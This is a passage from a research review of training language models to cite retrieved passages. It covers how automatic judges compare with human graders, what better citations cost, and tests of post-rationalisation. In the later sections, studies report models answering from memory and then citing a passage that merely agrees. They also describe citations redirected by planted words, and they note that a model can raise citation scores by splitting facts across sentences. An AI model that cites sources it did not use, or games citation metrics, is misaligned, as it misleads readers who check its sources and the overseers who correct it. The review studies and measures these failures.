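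The sample is still small. If the answers averaged four statements each, START's 7.7-point lead over ChatGPT has a margin of error of at least 11 points, so the two may be equally good. Its 30-point lead over Self-RAG is too large to be due to chance. The annotators judged only whether statements had support, not whether any citations were unnecessary.

Grading with the same model that guided training may add a few points, but it can't account for most of the improvement, because methods that didn't do this also improved. CaLF selected its data with AlignScore and still scored 81.5 on ASQA when TRUE graded it. *SelfCite* reports higher ALCE scores from its own reward than from using TRUE as the reward, even with TRUE as the grader.

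### How well automatic judges agree with people

The largest comparison comes from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both graded each citation as giving full, partial or no support.

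Four studies from 2026 tested newer judges on other material:

- Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had GPT-5 mini sort sentences in research reports into six categories, five of them for different mistakes or none.
- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) covers clinical claims backed by word-for-word quotations.
- *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tests three judges, including GPT-5.2, against two annotators.
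- *Averaging Bias* (2026) is about summaries rather than citations, but its judges face a similar task, deciding whether a source supports each sentence.

Cohen's κ in the table measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Material | Judge | Sample | Same label as people | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web answers, TREC 2024 | GPT-4o | 6,742 citations | 56% | about 0.33 |
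| Research reports | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences | 76% | 0.62 |
| Clinical claims with quotations | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 pairs | 89–91% | 0.81–0.86 |
| Multimodal search | Three models | About 100 claims per annotator | 80–95% | – |
| Summaries | Several models | 492 sentences | 71–90% | – |

The κ for TREC follows from the published totals for each label, which imply 34% agreement by chance. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human graders, finding no support for 18% of the citations, compared with 35% for the humans.

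The higher figures in the newer studies may reflect better judges, easier material or both. A short quotation takes less reading than a web passage. In the clinical study, the judge agreed with the two annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, which was on 91% of the pairs. In the search study, the three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%, which shows how much the result depends on the annotator.

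Human mistakes also lower the TREC figure. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 of the disagreements without relying on either earlier label. For those graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Assessors sometimes overlooked support in the middle of a passage, or approved a statement that the passage didn't contain but that they seemed to know was true. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit because a passage had a similar theme.

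A second language model is a poor way to settle disagreements between GPT-4o and human assessors. In these cases, Llama-3.1-405B tended to agree with GPT-4o (κ = 0.60) and disagreed with the assessors more often than chance would predict. If models make the same mistakes, selecting data with one and grading with another removes only part of the shared-judge problem.

When assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose from 56% to 72%. Some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to the label. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set-up for the following year, with GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge. In both years the graders looked only at the first citation on each sentence, so neither comparison covers statements that need two passages together to support them.

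Averages are much more dependable than single labels. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems in a similar order (rank correlation, Kendall's τ, above 0.79). An automatic judge can therefore be good enough to compare two finished models but still mislabel many preference pairs, because each pair depends on only a few judgments.

The choice of judge also changes the headline number. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same answers to scientific questions. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest. On 208 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had labelled, the checkers differed as follows:

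| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the range comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. But the SciFact error rates don't carry over exactly to the answers. DeBERTa-NLI accepted only a quarter of the supported SciFact claims but more than 80% of the citations in the answers. A checker therefore needs to be tested on the kind of text it will grade.

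A citation filter needs testing on realistic errors. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of bad citations that pointed to unrelated passages from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, whose sources were on topic. Developers who test their filter on randomly damaged citations could easily overestimate how many realistic errors it catches.

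The checkers disagreed most about which citations were bad. In a sample of 300, three checkers largely agreed on which citations were good, but when one flagged citations as bad, another accepted 60% to 80% of them. This matters for training because using a different checker would change the rejected half of many preference pairs.

### What better citations cost

On ASQA, most methods improved both citations and correctness. But on ELI5, three of the four methods tested on Llama-2-13B reduced the number of reference claims the model covered.

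The passages explain most of this. Huang and colleagues, who developed the fine-grained rewards, found that the five passages supplied for each ELI5 question contained only 9.1% of the reference claims. ChatGPT's answers covered 13.5%, so at least 30% of what it got right must have come from memory. The three Llama-2-13B models with the best ELI5 citations covered between 8.9% and 9.8%, close to the 9.1% in the passages, although the questions and passages in these tests were not identical.

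This fits the explanation suggested for START, that a model which stays close to its passages leaves out information it could otherwise have given. APO's model kept its share at 13.5%, and its citation F1 was only 25.2. Leaving out unsupported claims helps a reader who wants to check every sentence, but not one who wants a complete answer. Better search could recover the missing information, but citation training can't.

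The trade-off is sharper for questions whose answers are lists. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on QAMPARI, it scored 23.1 for finding the right items with only the correctness reward, 12.6 with only the citation rewards, and 17.5 with both. The citation rewards raised citation recall by just four or five points.

A model can also raise its score by putting fewer facts in each sentence. Citation recall gives no credit for partial support, so a sentence with three facts, one of them unsupported, scores 0, while the same facts split across three sentences score 0.67. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a one-fact sentence passes 90% of the time and a three-fact sentence 73%.

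A sentence copied from a passage is certain to agree with it, and Huang and colleagues noticed that their model copied more after training. It often made mistakes when it paraphrased. Of the citation errors they examined, 63% were misreadings of the cited passage and only 5% were mix-ups between passage numbers. Much of the remaining problem is therefore reading comprehension, which a model doesn't learn from preference pairs that differ only in a passage number.

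Correctness scores may not show these changes because they count only the expected facts, so it helps to report answer length, facts per statement and overlap with the passages alongside citation F1. If citation F1 rises while the other three stay steady, the model has probably learned to cite better.

### New subjects, languages and longer documents

The gains carry over to new subjects but are usually smaller. Huang and colleagues tested their model on ExpertQA, whose specialist questions were not in its training data. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% after imitation to 66.1%, compared with 57.0% for ChatGPT. The share of factually correct claims barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%, so the answers became easier to check but hardly more accurate. They also became shorter, with 14% fewer sentences.

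Models still cite more accurately on the kinds of questions they were trained on, as CaLF's weaker ELI5 results after training on ASQA showed. But a low score on a new test set may reflect a harder test rather than poor transfer. A3 trained Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia, and the model scored 82.9 on ASQA, which uses Wikipedia passages, but 50.3 on ELI5, which uses web pages. GPT-4, without that training, also dropped from 74.7 to 50.8, so ELI5's greater difficulty probably explains most of the 33-point drop for A3's model.

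A3's training also improved answers on two question sets where Wang and colleagues measured only correctness. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 50.0% on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and from 19.8% to 39.0% on FanOutQA, which requires facts from many documents. Learning to find the relevant passage seems to help a weak model both answer correctly and cite.

There is much less evidence about languages other than English. ASQA, ELI5 and StrategyQA are all in English, and Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation of A3, particularly for languages with more varied word forms. LongBench-Cite includes Chinese questions, but no project in the main table reports training in one language and testing citations in another.

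START and A3 limited training inputs to 2,048 tokens, enough for five short passages and a question, so their results don't show how the models would cite a long report. SelfCite's results show transfer from citing sentences in long documents to citing ALCE's short passages, but not from short passages to long documents.

Scores on long documents also depend on the task. GPT-4o, prompted to cite, averaged 65.6 on LongBench-Cite, but it scored 80.6 on questions about a single document, 53.4 on questions that combine several, and 46.7 on real user requests. Results for long, open-ended user requests should be closer to 46.7 than to the average.

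### Where things stand in 2026

Newer models still make citation errors, though estimates of how often vary with the task. Goo and colleagues found that 3% to 18% of citations were unsupported across four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families, with 27 to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models a fixed set of retrieved papers, so this range doesn't include the errors that poor searches would add.

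Research agents do worse. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open systems in which some models search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. To see where mistakes began, the researchers checked each model's output only against the text it had received. On 20 research tasks, models that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences, while most of the others made many more.

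In one of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were claims that its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a source or using notes that had no source. Working from unsourced notes differs from most citation training, in which every passage is numbered.

Hirsch and colleagues improved citation accuracy without any training by making two changes to the system. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it extracts from the sources instead of another model's notes. Citation recall rose by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7. Many of the gains from preference training are about as large, although the tests are too different to compare directly.

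Models make far more errors when they write references from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models for academic references and checked all 69,557 against three databases. Overall, 41.7% had no match, with rates ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, and newer ones weren't always better. Haiku 4.5's predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had a lower rate of 48.8%.

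Another model searched the web for 75 of the missing references and found eight, so some of them do exist. Naser also reports that requests for recent work produced more invented references than requests for classic work (74.1% versus 55.0%), but both figures are well above the overall rate, which should fall between them. None of these numbers applies to a model that cites from supplied passages.

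Scores from commercial systems are little help in judging the training methods. Claude Citations scored 81.3 on LongBench-Cite in early 2025, and an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, scored 67.2 when prompted to cite. The two differ in much more than citation, so the gap doesn't show how much any citation training helped.

None of the experiments in the main table trained a model close to the strongest of 2026, so we don't know whether the gains hold for such models. GopherCite, with 280 billion parameters, benefited greatly from preference training in 2022, but despite its size it isn't strong by current standards. PA-RAG's citation stage gives some reason to expect smaller gains, since the model that started with the highest score improved least.

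Strong models still have room to improve. In one system that Hirsch and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5 as its orchestrator, 16.8% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. For a model at that level, training on the easy errors in many synthetic datasets would probably help little, and the automatic judges would have to detect mistakes that a very capable model had missed.

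## Whether the model used the source it cites

A high citation score doesn't rule out post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how a model decides to cite in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other. The decision depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. It depended less on the model's state at the answer word than one would expect if the model cited the document because the answer came from there. Multiplying the output of the components involved by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. The model may therefore decide whether to cite in parallel with answering, rather than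 as a result of it. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than these results suggest.

### Who needs to know

Post-rationalisation matters little to a reader who only wants to verify a claim. People also write from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and their readers can still check the claim against it.

Some systems deliberately draft the answer first and cite afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding or verifying citations after drafting. Citing after drafting covered more of the answer, with competitive correctness, while citing during writing favoured precision. Gao and colleagues had much worse results when they attached passages to ChatGPT's finished answers, so performance depends on how the citations are added.

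Where a claim came from matters more to someone who has to fix a wrong answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that a supporting source does little to explain why a model wrote something, and so does little to help correct it. They had training data in mind, but the same applies to supplied passages. A company that corrects an error in its manual needs to know whether the model's answers will change, and they won't if the model answers from memory.

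Post-rationalisation can also mislead readers who check the citation. A model that picks sources to match its answer may pass over a passage that contradicts that answer, and a reader who opens only the cited passage won't see the contradiction.

### Moving a citation with a few copied words

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalisation and ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere:

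1. The model answers a question from five passages, with citations.
2. A program copies a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and adds it to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The bare phrase supports nothing, so if the model cites the passage containing it, the model was probably matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. That goes too far, because the test measures how often copied words can lead the model to cite a passage, not how often an ordinary citation is unfaithful.

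Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. When asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its input.

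### What the control changes

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked. They ran the model on the same passages without the planted words, and subtracted the rate at which it cited the chosen passage anyway. The effect of this depends on where the words go:

- **A retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite.** Removing the words restores the original input. The model always picks its most probable next word in these tests, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The control rate is zero by design.
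- **A passage from another question.** The model might cite the new passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan had to measure this. It happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases.
- **A passage the answer already cites for another sentence.** If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, which looks like rampant post-rationalisation. But the control rate is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage for being cited. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points.

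The high raw rates in the last case are therefore an artefact of how the test selects passages. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence they had copied from, the control rate was almost zero, and planting raised it by 11 to 20 points.

This artefact probably doesn't explain Wallat and colleagues' high figures, since they looked for citations on the copied phrase itself. The figures are more likely high because Command R+ can put several citations on one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and still cite the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the original to cite the passage with the planted words.

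### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, all trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded all three for correct answers, and it also rewarded one of them, R-Search, for steps in its searches. For the test, Khan and Bhuyan turned off searching and gave every model the same five passages per question. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets, including RAGTruth, whose passages are web text.

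The table shows how often the citation followed words planted in a previously uncited passage:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training made no detectable difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the other, R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the base model on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was not statistically significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

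The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a large relative improvement. On that dataset, the confidence interval for Search-R1 extends to 6.9 points below the base model. Search-R1 also declined to answer 42% of those questions, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two models' rates are based on different sets of questions.

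The effect of the planted words may also have a more innocent explanation. Khan and Bhuyan told the models to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the answer's words. In the Ledger example, that passage already mentions the Joker, so a model could read the added words as a clumsy statement of who plays him. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this applies. The test also can't show where the name "Heath Ledger" came from, since the model may have read it in passage 1 both times.

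### What this means for citation training

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that developers have to reward faithfulness directly. Their results are consistent with that, but their experiment didn't test it. The agents' rewards didn't depend on which passage they cited, so the experiment can't show that citation preference data fails.

Such data might even improve the test result without making the model more faithful. The cartoon summary is a poor source for a claim about the film, and PA-RAG and A3 train models to reject poor sources. A model could learn to keep citing passage 1 because that passage supports the answer better, but still write the answer from memory.

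Wallat and colleagues ran the planting test on one citation-trained model, Command R+. According to Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, the model's public description, Cohere trained it to cite through supervised and preference fine-tuning. Such training doesn't guarantee a good result, but Wallat and colleagues had no version of the model without it for comparison. The model's default procedure may also have contributed to the result. It lists the documents it will cite, writes the whole answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. The papers on APO, START, A3, PA-RAG and SelfCite don't report a planting test, so there is no measurement of faithfulness before and after training on citation pairs.

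### Changing the fact instead of the citation

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use a different test to check where an answer came from. They take a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, change it everywhere in the passages, and ask the question again. If the model repeats the original number, they count the answer as coming from memory.

Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false date when the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. But when they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952, it still wrote 1977 from memory and cited three of them. On ASQA, answers from memory made up 1.2% of the total for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models tested included a citation in 89% to 100% of these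 answers.

The rates depend on how believable the new number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is the better estimate. Small leaks of the true date also raise the rate. An early version of the test left passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics" unchanged, and the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

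### Training data that targets reliance

Among methods that create preference pairs for citation, SelfCite's context-ablation reward comes closest to targeting whether the model relied on the source it cites. Other projects train models either to rely on the passages or to report that reliance honestly.

*Context-DPO* (2024) builds preference pairs from passages with false facts. The reasoning in the chosen answer relies on the false fact, and the reasoning in the rejected answer relies on the true one. If the passage says the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950, the chosen answer is 1950 and the rejected answer is 1940, the correct year. A model that answered from memory would give the rejected answer, so the pair directly rewards using the passage. But these pairs don't train the model to report which passage it used, and they teach it to repeat a source's mistakes.

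*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains a model to report accurately what influenced its answer. The model answers a question and adds a line naming the information it says it relied on, which can be a retrieved passage, a user's suggestion, a tool's output or another AI's answer. A program measures whether that information influenced the answer and rewrites only the last line to match. The model then learns to imitate the corrected examples. Of these methods, this is the closest to training on faithful citations, though it doesn't use preference pairs.

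Two reinforcement learning methods reward search agents for how they use evidence. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) gives credit to steps that depend on the retrieved text. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent record what it remembers separately from what it finds, and declare which source it used. The agent earns a bonus if its answer matches that source. In the paper's tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of reasoning without a basis in the available information was about 4%, compared with 16% for Search-R1. But if memory and the search results agree, the agent gets the bonus whichever one it declares.

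Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, with a penalty whenever the citation moves to the passage with the planted words, but they haven't tried it. The two answers they compare could also form a preference pair. In the Ledger example, the chosen answer would cite passage 1 and the rejected one passage 4. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained this way might learn to discount the ends of passages unless the position varied.

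### Why reliance is hard to label

To build preference pairs that teach faithful citation, a developer needs to know which citation points to the source the model used. Abbas and colleagues compared ten automatic scores on the same answers, measuring how often each score ranked an answer from memory as more suspicious than an answer from the passages. Guessing would give 0.5. An entailment model averaged 0.51 across six language models. Scores based on the two halves of SelfCite's reward averaged 0.59 for the probability drop and 0.67 for the probability hold. The SelfCite-based scores were designed to compare citations, not to detect answers from memory, but the results give reason to doubt that training on these scores makes citations faithful.

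The entailment result mostly shows that the entailment model was poor at comparing numbers. None of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory cited a passage containing the number in the answer, and the entailment model still missed the contradiction. Abbas and colleagues instead argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, but that couldn't happen here because they had removed the true number from every passage. Their argument does hold for unaltered passages, where even a perfect support check would accept a post-rationalised citation.

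The best score, at 0.79, measured how much the passages changed the model's certainty at the disputed number. Even this score mainly detects what the model knows. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but when given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. At best, 45% of the answers the score flagged came from memory.

Changing the facts gives better labels, which matched the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time. But the method only works on answers with a number that can be changed, which make up about 70% of ASQA answers and only 16.5% of ELI5 answers. Capable models may also detect the change. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer repeated the false number but included an objection to it, which almost never happened with smaller models. The label also describes only what the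 model does when its memory and the passage conflict. When they agree, the model may draw on both, so there may be no single source.

Correct labels would also create a scoring problem. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. ALCE gives an uncited statement a recall of 0, so a model that learned to leave out these citations could become more faithful while its citation F1 fell.
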